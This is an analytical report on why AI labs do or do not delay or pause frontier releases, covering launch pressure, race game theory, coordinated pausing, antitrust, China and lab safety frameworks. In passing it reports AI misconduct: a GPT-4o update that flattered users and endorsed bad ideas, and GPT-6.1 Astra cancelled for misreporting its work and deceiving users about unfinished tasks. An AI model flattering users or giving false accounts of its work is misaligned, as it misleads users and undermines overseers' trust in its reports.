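### When pressure won

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in a single week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already set. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

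OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, though it was not the best way to do them. Tests can still stop a launch with a fixed date, but staff have to ask for a delay that everyone around them hopes to avoid. Amodei, by contrast, gave the testers of Claude 3.7 Sonnet more time than they had asked for.

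In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week for the reasoning model o3. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. People who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition for the shorter testing periods.

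OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save months of repetitive work, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for. The late discoveries in GPT-4 suggest that people can take a while to find them.

Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed even their bad ideas. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said afterwards that some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users had liked the new version in a trial. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so the testers had no figures to support their impression. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, which it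 later called the wrong decision.

The pressure to launch in this case came from users' approval, and a rival's launch date played no obvious part. A company that depends on subscriptions wants that approval, but it is a poor guide when the model's fault is flattery. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on those grounds 17 months later.

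The evidence from 2026 is less direct. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after calling its safeguards inadequate, while investors were already discussing the company's stock market launch. The timing gives reason to suspect that Anthropic rushed the release, but doesn't prove it.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is a more likely case. The company had gone more than ten weeks without a new flagship. It made last-minute changes and released a model it knew was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles. OpenAI may have judged this fault minor enough to accept. But it had cancelled the previous model partly for misreporting its work, and a second cancellation would have hurt the company much more than the first.

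### Why did Anthropic's shares rise?

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day it announced the delay, Nolan reported, less than two weeks after the largest stock market launch on record. If investors had thought that waiting was very damaging, the shares should have fallen.

The 7% rise is far more than the delay itself could plausibly be worth. Estimates of Anthropic's value around the time of its launch ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so the rise added roughly $105 billion to $140 billion. A revenue loss of $8.2 billion is only about half a percent of that value. Even if investors had subtracted all of it, the fall would have been hard to distinguish from a new share's ordinary price swings.

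Other news may therefore explain most of the rise. According to Nolan, rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts thought the claims were exaggerated, but investors may have taken them as a sign that the company's models were strong. In his essay, Amodei also asked Congress for rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of its own caution. Some investors may also have read the delay as a sign that Anthropic was confident in its lead, or welcomed the possibility that it would spend less.

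To isolate the effect of the delay, an analyst would compare the rise in Anthropic's share price with how similar shares moved that day and with how much Anthropic's own shares usually move in a day. The second comparison is difficult because Anthropic's shares had traded for less than two weeks. The opening price also reflects only investors' first reaction, and some may not have believed that the delay would hold.

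Still, the rise counts against the common argument that a listed company cannot slow down because its shareholders would punish it at once. Anthropic's shareholders did not punish a six-week delay during which its current products stayed on sale. They might react differently to a six-month delay, or to one that let a rival take the lead.

### Publicity, or a shortage of computers?

A delay that pleases investors could be a form of advertising. A few days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. On this reading, labs talk about safety when they want to spend less. Anthropic had some reason to want that, since $5 billion of short-term computing turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter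 into a loss of $567 million in the third. But the company also has $895.4 billion of computing commitments, so it still plans to spend heavily.

Labs might also present a shortage of computing power as caution. On September 10, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because it could not meet demand for GPT-6 Astra. That week, Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs. Siddiqui reported the two together and called them a "double-pause".

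OpenAI attributed its training pauses to security and alignment, and its halt on new $200 subscriptions to limited capacity. Sottiaux said the $200 plan, which allows 20 times as much use as the cheaper Plus plan, put the most strain on the company's systems. He called the halt the smallest step that would keep access as broad as possible while OpenAI worked on adding capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access.

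The shortage was real, and it fits some of what OpenAI did next. OpenAI paused training about two weeks after the halt, which could have freed chips for customers. It then cancelled its largest new model and released a smaller, cheaper one, which a company short of capacity might also do.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's main aim was not to save capacity. Its first training pause began in early August, a month before GPT-6 Astra went on sale and caused the rush. As part of that slowdown, OpenAI adopted monitoring that uses a good deal of extra computing power, which would be an odd choice if it mainly wanted to save capacity. OpenAI was also open about its shortages, as it had been in November 2023 when a shortage led it to halt sign-ups for the Plus plan. That makes it less likely that it needed safety as an excuse.

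The shortage probably made the September decisions easier without being their main cause. When chips are scarce, a lab that stops a training run can use them to serve paying customers, so it loses less by stopping. The same may be true of Anthropic, which had bought a lot of short-term capacity in the third quarter. Amodei replies that the company delayed training to meet a higher standard, and that it has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

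Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because Amodei openly wants other labs to notice and copy what Anthropic does. He presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in the laws he proposes. Anthropic therefore gets something in return for waiting, though that does not make the delay insincere. Two other cases are better evidence that publicity is not the only motive. The public learned of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay from a magazine three months later, and OpenAI's reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was unflattering.

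Anthropic may also have chosen a good time to wait. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argued that OpenAI's safety problems had already slowed it by about six weeks that autumn. He also thought Chinese labs were falling behind because American labs had made it harder to train a model on a stronger model's answers. If he is right, Anthropic could wait until January without losing much ground to either, but it could lose far more from the same delay in a year when its rivals weren't slowed.

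## Would a lab wait if its rivals did not?

A lab loses most from a delay when its competitors keep going, so it may not wait even when it believes everyone would be better off if they all waited. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this happens and gives some idea of what would have to change.

### Two labs and a risky release

Suppose two labs each have a new model and must decide whether to release it now or wait until it is safer. Each early release adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each lab would lose 100 units. Both labs therefore lose an average of 5 units for each early release, even if one of them waits. A lab that waits alone also loses 10 units in sales to the other.

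If both labs release, the chance of disaster rises by ten percentage points and each lab can expect to lose 10. If both wait, each gets 0. If only one waits, it loses 5 from the risk and 10 in sales, for a total of −15. Its rival also loses 5 from the risk but gains 10 in sales, for a total of +5.

| | Lab B releases | Lab B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A releases | A −10, B −10 | A +5, B −15 |
| Lab A waits | A −15, B +5 | A 0, B 0 |

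Lab A does better by releasing, whatever Lab B does. If B releases, A gets −10 by releasing and −15 by waiting. If B waits, A gets +5 by releasing and 0 by waiting. The same is true for B, so both release and get −10, though each would get 0 if both waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the real labs.

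A lab gets all the extra sales from releasing but bears only half of the expected damage to the two companies, so A would release even if it fully trusted B to wait. Better information about the danger wouldn't help either, since both labs already know the risk exactly. The game leaves out the damage to everyone else.

Releasing adds 5 to a lab's risk, so it is worth doing only if the sales at stake are more than 5. Suppose they are 4. If its rival releases, a lab gets −9 by waiting and −10 by releasing. If its rival waits, it gets 0 by waiting and −1 by releasing. Waiting is better in both cases, so both labs wait without any agreement.

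Anthropic offers a rough comparison with a real lab. The highest estimate of the revenue it could lose from a six-week delay was about half a percent of the company's value. If the delay reduced the chance of losing the whole company by more than about half a percentage point, it would be worth the lost revenue even if no rival waited. Nobody knows whether six weeks would reduce the risk that much, and a lab that fell behind permanently would lose far more than six weeks of growth.

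### Customers, courts and laws

Customers can reduce a lab's losses from a delay by staying with the lab or by paying more for a model they trust. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, doubted that this pressure is strong enough in AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. But they also noted that the first company into a market often loses to later ones, which can learn from its research. If that is true of AI, labs may overestimate what they lose by waiting.

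Liability raises the cost of releasing. Suppose a court would make a lab pay 120 in damages if its own model caused the disaster. With a 5% chance of that, releasing costs the lab another 6 on average, so releasing is profitable only if the sales at stake are more than 11. If they are 10, both labs wait. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over.

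A fine of 6 for releasing a model too early would have the same effect, and the government could collect it without waiting for a disaster. A law could also forbid early release. Askell and colleagues thought such pressures were the most likely reason drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't generally race to the bottom on safety.

They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust one another to cooperate, they gain a lot if everyone does, a company loses little if it cooperates alone, a company gains little by taking advantage of the others' cooperation, and everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates.

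Trust starts to matter once a lab gains less by releasing alone. Suppose a lab that waits alone still loses 10 in sales, but its rival picks up only 3 because the other customers put off buying. Releasing alone then gives −2, which is worse than waiting together. But a lab should still release if its rival does, so each wants to do what the other does. With these numbers, a lab should wait if it thinks the other is more than about 71% likely to wait.

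Repetition can help even in the original game, since labs face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each lab waits until the other releases early, then releases early in every later round. The first lab to release early gains 5 in that round and loses 10 in every later one. Waiting is then the better choice if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. Askell and colleagues warned that very fast progress could make the race more like a single round, because one model might decide it before anyone could respond.

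### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between any number of teams to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

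A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

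*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity therefore make the race less safe. With a *μ* of 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and cause a disaster 60% of the time. Halving the enmity reduces the five teams' chance of disaster to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the results of their formulas for the same example, where *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1.

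| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know their own capability or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind.

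There are two exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if everyone's capability is public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also slightly reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

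A later model, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies the finding on information. Learning where they stand may lead rivals to cut corners if they are close, but to compete less if they are far apart.

The 2013 model fits today's labs only partly. It describes a single race with one winner, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other several times and both make money. Its teams also choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. But it suggests that a close race among several hostile labs is about the worst setting in which to expect a lab to wait.

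### What newer models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the labs race, put half of their computing power into making models more capable, and reach the second stage in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they instead chose one speed together to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

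If only one lab slowed to that speed, its rivals would slow a little too, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the common rule. These numbers are illustrative, since Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and assumed the racing speed. The model also keeps each lab's safety spending fixed, so it leaves out what a lab might gain by moving staff to safety work during a delay, as Anthropic says it has done.

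If the danger starts at 75%, a lab deciding alone accepts another month's delay only if the month reduces the danger 33 times as much as the labs would require if they decided together. Most of that difference comes from competition for market leadership. If the danger starts at 25%, the multiple falls to about seven.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about labs that care only about profit. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race if this risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms can hold each other to a safer pace. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm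 expects the other to do.

In the slower outcome, a leader sometimes waits even though its rival doesn't. The trailing firm races to catch up, while the leader advances to a certain point beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until its rival or the safety research catches up. The leader pauses because a disaster would destroy profits it already has. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make this outcome more likely. It becomes less likely when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

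This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' result, in which more information meant more danger, because their teams learned how close the race was but could do nothing about it afterwards. Firms that can see each other speed up can respond. A lab might reasonably want its rivals to know that it has paused without telling them how good its unreleased model is.

Labs may keep racing even if they can see whether their rivals have paused. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with those remarks and studies two firms that can each stop for good. If news of a stop travels too slowly, the firms may never stop. If each thinks it quite likely that the other will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust,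 faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm prefers to see the other stop before it stops itself.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also points to the fear of losing. In the experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but added to a risk they would bear personally. The results suggested that the opponent's behaviour, early habits and fear of falling behind led people to take risks, and that their general taste for risk could not explain this alone. The participants were playing a simple game, not running a company, but a lab's managers probably feel the same fear.

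### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a lab can change its rivals' incentives by setting an example. In his account, recruits, customers and press attention can all spread good practice, labs can adopt safety methods that a rival publishes, and detailed reports on risk can help the public oversee the whole industry. He calls this the Race to the Top, and says the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In the two-lab game, this dynamic would reduce what a lab loses by waiting alone, and might turn the loss into a gain.

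There is some evidence for a race to the top. Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators within about a day, and six companies later signed a White House accord that calls for outside evaluators or auditors. But no rival is known to have matched Anthropic's training delay in the first days after it became public. This is roughly what the theory would predict, because a lab can copy a rival's safety method without falling behind, but if it copies a delay, it gives up the advantage it just gained. The race to the top should therefore work better for testing and disclosure than for waiting.

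Critics reply that a safety-minded lab at the front also speeds up the race. Amodei partly accepts this. He writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has managed the tension imperfectly. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay on AI's dangers, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had essentially affirmed his commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

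In Gan's model, adding a third lab to a race between two raises the share of computing power that each lab puts into capabilities research from 11% to 50%, and the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. But all of Gan's labs are equally careful, so the model leaves out the benefit Amodei claims, that one lab's example makes the others more careful. Anthropic would have to improve its rivals' behaviour a great deal to make up for an effect of that size. The critics would have to show that the other labs would have gone more slowly without Anthropic. ChatGPT set off the rush while Anthropic was still keeping its first chatbot private, which suggests that the race would have begun anyway.

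The same reasoning affects Anthropic's view of a pause. In a 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, the company wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation it thought was missing. It also warned that everyone might be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. Felstead (2026) quotes these passages in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and objects that every lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going.

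Anthropic said in the same essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Its November delay went ahead without that condition. The two are consistent, because six weeks is probably too short to change who leads. For the same reason, the delay is little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a longer one that made it lose the lead.

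### Coordinated pausing

If labs would wait together but not alone, they could agree in advance on when to stop. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
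3. Other developers learn of the result, from the lab, the press or a third party, and also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

Labs would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing research that could help others build one. That would be expensive, and Alaga and Schuett wanted it to be rare. They relayed advice that labs should plan other uses for the idle computers and avoid promising release dates.

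In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability. It held back some of its work, but no rival had to do the same. Under the scheme, OpenAI would have stopped training Astra altogether, and Anthropic, Google and Meta would have stopped work on similar models. OpenAI would then have had less reason to fear falling behind, and that fear was the main obstacle in the two-lab game.

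Alaga and Schuett did not define how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause under their scheme, or which models count as similar, and labs could argue over both for weeks. A lab also has a reason not to test too thoroughly, since a dangerous result would stop the whole industry, itself included. Alaga and Schuett designed the scheme for dangerous capabilities but thought it could in principle use alignment tests too. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its work, might then trigger a pause. It is less clear why other labs should stop for such a fault, since a similar model from another company might not have it.

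### Could labs legally agree to wait?

Competition law restricts many agreements between rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms under the rule of reason, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors promise each other not to develop or sell new products for a time.

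Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme, and Felstead (2025) assessed the legal risk of each in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

| Version | What makes labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab's own decision, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Easier to defend, but still a risk |
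| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None from complying with it |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A court might not accept safety as an excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

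Felstead thinks courts might treat a monitored pause in AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a lab would have to risk years of lawsuits and triple damages to find out. State attorneys general and private companies can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. In 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were considering new guidance on cooperation between competitors. The agencies could use it to specify when a safety pause qualifies for the more lenient test.

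Labs can still slow down separately and watch what the others do. American courts don't treat companies as having made an illegal agreement when they merely respond to each other's independent decisions. A lab can therefore announce its own delay and hope that others follow, as Anthropic did in November. This is much weaker than a contract, because any lab can resume without breaking a promise. But it may be enough if labs face the same choice repeatedly and can see what their rivals are doing.

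### The employees' statement and Altman's proposal

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government for help getting those tools, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

More than 1,200 people had signed the statement by July 29, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped to establish common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. He also wanted labs to voluntarily start designing ways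 to do so before the government got involved.

In the version of the game where trust matters, a lab is more likely to wait if it knows that its rivals' leading scientists also want to wait, and that its rivals know the same about its own scientists. But the employees who signed could not commit their companies, and the companies gave up nothing when they signed. Meta's chief scientist signed, and seven weeks later Mark Zuckerberg refused to take part in a coordinated slowdown.

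Altman supported the idea from the start. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that, by his account, OpenAI researchers had helped shape the statement, and that he had talked with the White House about building tools for pacing. Siddiqui reported that when Altman raised a joint pause or slowdown with his staff in September, he admitted that the other labs might refuse.

No joint slowdown is known to have followed. OpenAI paused training that month and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, but each acted alone. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk considered artificial general intelligence a greater danger than nuclear weapons, but Musk announced no delay. The largest American labs signed the White House accord on September 29, but Gan notes that it does not limit how fast they develop AI.

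The leaders of several labs had said publicly that they would like to slow down together, but they did not. Antitrust law, from which Amodei had sought a waiver, is part of the reason. But the law did not stop any lab from slowing down by itself, and it does not explain Meta's refusal.

### What about China?

Even if every American lab agreed to wait, Chinese labs might not. Many people in the industry and in government consider this the best reason to keep going. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments don't set the rules for it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, objected in June when the government restricted access to new American models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported his warning that the United States would put itself at risk if it abandoned its strategy of winning the AI race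 through innovation.

Competition with China is a stronger argument against a long slowdown by all American labs than against a short delay by one. If Anthropic alone waits six weeks, OpenAI and Google can keep the American lead, and China gains little. A year's delay by all American labs could erase that lead, which Amodei puts at no more than six to twelve months.

Amodei proposes slowing down while limiting China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, thanks partly to export controls. If those controls work, Chinese labs may take longer to catch up, and American labs could use some of that time for safety. But Chinese labs can also improve their methods or copy what American labs publish, so this approach supports a limited slowdown better than a long one.

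Racing may not even be in America's interest. The prisoner's dilemma assumes that each country does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that people overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Winning also would not protect a country that could not control the AI it had built, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race leaves less time to solve alignment and encourages secrecy.

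*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that governments might then slow down out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. If so, a high enough risk would make both countries willing to hold back. But both governments would have to believe that the risk is high, and neither welcomed the September call to slow down.

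An agreement between the two would also leave others out. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence. Few of them are likely to have the computing power to compete at the frontier now, so a deal among a handful of participants might work for some years, though probably not forever.

Hostility between countries can also make labs less cautious. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams take fewer precautions when enmity is high, because the more firmly each side believes that the other's victory would be a catastrophe, the more risk it will accept to prevent it. Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead expresses high enmity in this sense, though he may be right about the danger.

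In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could let each country learn sooner when the other's models have gone wrong, but it doesn't limit what either may build.

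## Do labs keep their written promises to stop?

Labs can make restraint easier to trust by promising it publicly. Anthropic published the first detailed policy of this kind in September 2023, and its main American rivals had all published at least a draft by February 2025. Companies have since loosened some of these promises. The best known of those was Anthropic's commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, which it dropped in February 2026. Nine months later, Anthropic reached a threshold at which it might have had to pause under that commitment.

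### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They agreed, for example, to test models before release, guard the weights of unreleased ones and publish a report on each significant new model, but they did not promise to delay any models.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, agreed to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This is the plainest promise to stop that the leading labs have made together. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

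The companies also agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then. It said it would finish the document within three months but took six.

### Five safety frameworks

The labs' own frameworks contain more specific rules. The table compares five frameworks and gives the date of each version, since companies revise them often.

| Lab and version | When the lab promises to hold back | Who decides | What lets it go ahead |
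|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it either clearly leads or has strong evidence that its rivals are safe | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong case that it has contained the risk, safety that matches its rivals', or the loss of its lead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches High capability (no deployment) or Critical capability (no further development) | Management, advised by an internal group | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
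| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level (no general release) | A corporate governance body | A safety case that this body finds adequate |
| Meta, February 2025 | The risk is high (no release) or critical (no further development) | Senior managers | Measures that reduce the risk to moderate |
| xAI, August 2025 | A model exceeds numerical limits on lying or on answering dangerous requests | The company | Scores below the limits |

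In all five cases, the company decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold for stopping. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but management has the final say, The Decoder reported. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, normally decide together.

Most of the conditions for going ahead also depend on judgement. Careful people could disagree about whether a safeguard "sufficiently" reduces a risk, or whether a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) is adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had said too little about how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

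xAI avoided this problem by setting numbers, but one of them was very lenient. It would accept a model that lied in just under half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

Meta used the strongest words, "stop development", but the rule applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

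These frameworks also cover only some of the reasons for holding a model back. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It did not track whether a model deceives users about unfinished work, so the framework alone would probably not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's framework did not require it to restrict Mythos either. In two of the most important cases of restraint in 2026, the companies therefore went beyond what they had promised in writing.

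OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying this system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The company allowed itself an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe.

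Anthropic loosened the policy in steps. In October 2024 it raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It said the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of well. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. That ability would now lead only to more tests and faster preparation.

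The 2024 version also had a broader exception for competition. If another developer passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to admit how high that risk was and press the US government to regulate.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its level 3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees would be able to steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level. This may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections.

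Anthropic's promise to pause was still in place then. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed temporary measures if the required safeguards weren't ready. If those measures were also inadequate, the company would have to withdraw the model, or pause the training of one at least as capable.

Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on February 24. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company dropped its pause commitment and turned some future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these was RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting model weights against very capable state hackers. GovAI stressed that Anthropic was not lowering any safeguard it already had.

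The main reason was competition. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the policy, the company argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

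Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. So it gave up the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

Anthropic had a second reason, more to do with engineering. It had found that listing the exact controls for future models in advance was too rigid. A rule written in 2023 could easily require the wrong safeguard in 2026, and pausing over an outdated requirement does not improve safety. This is a good argument for rewriting the list of safeguards, but it does not explain why Anthropic also dropped the promise to stop if it lacked adequate ones.

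Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. He also asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. One critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied before sailing past the Sirens. A board member later used the same image to describe what Anthropic no longer wanted to do.

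The critics are right about the main point. Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, so it could foresee that a pause might put it behind, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company that made it. In its defence, Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it announced the change openly, which was better than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it in practice.

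Some former allies no longer give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

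### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two narrower ones. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

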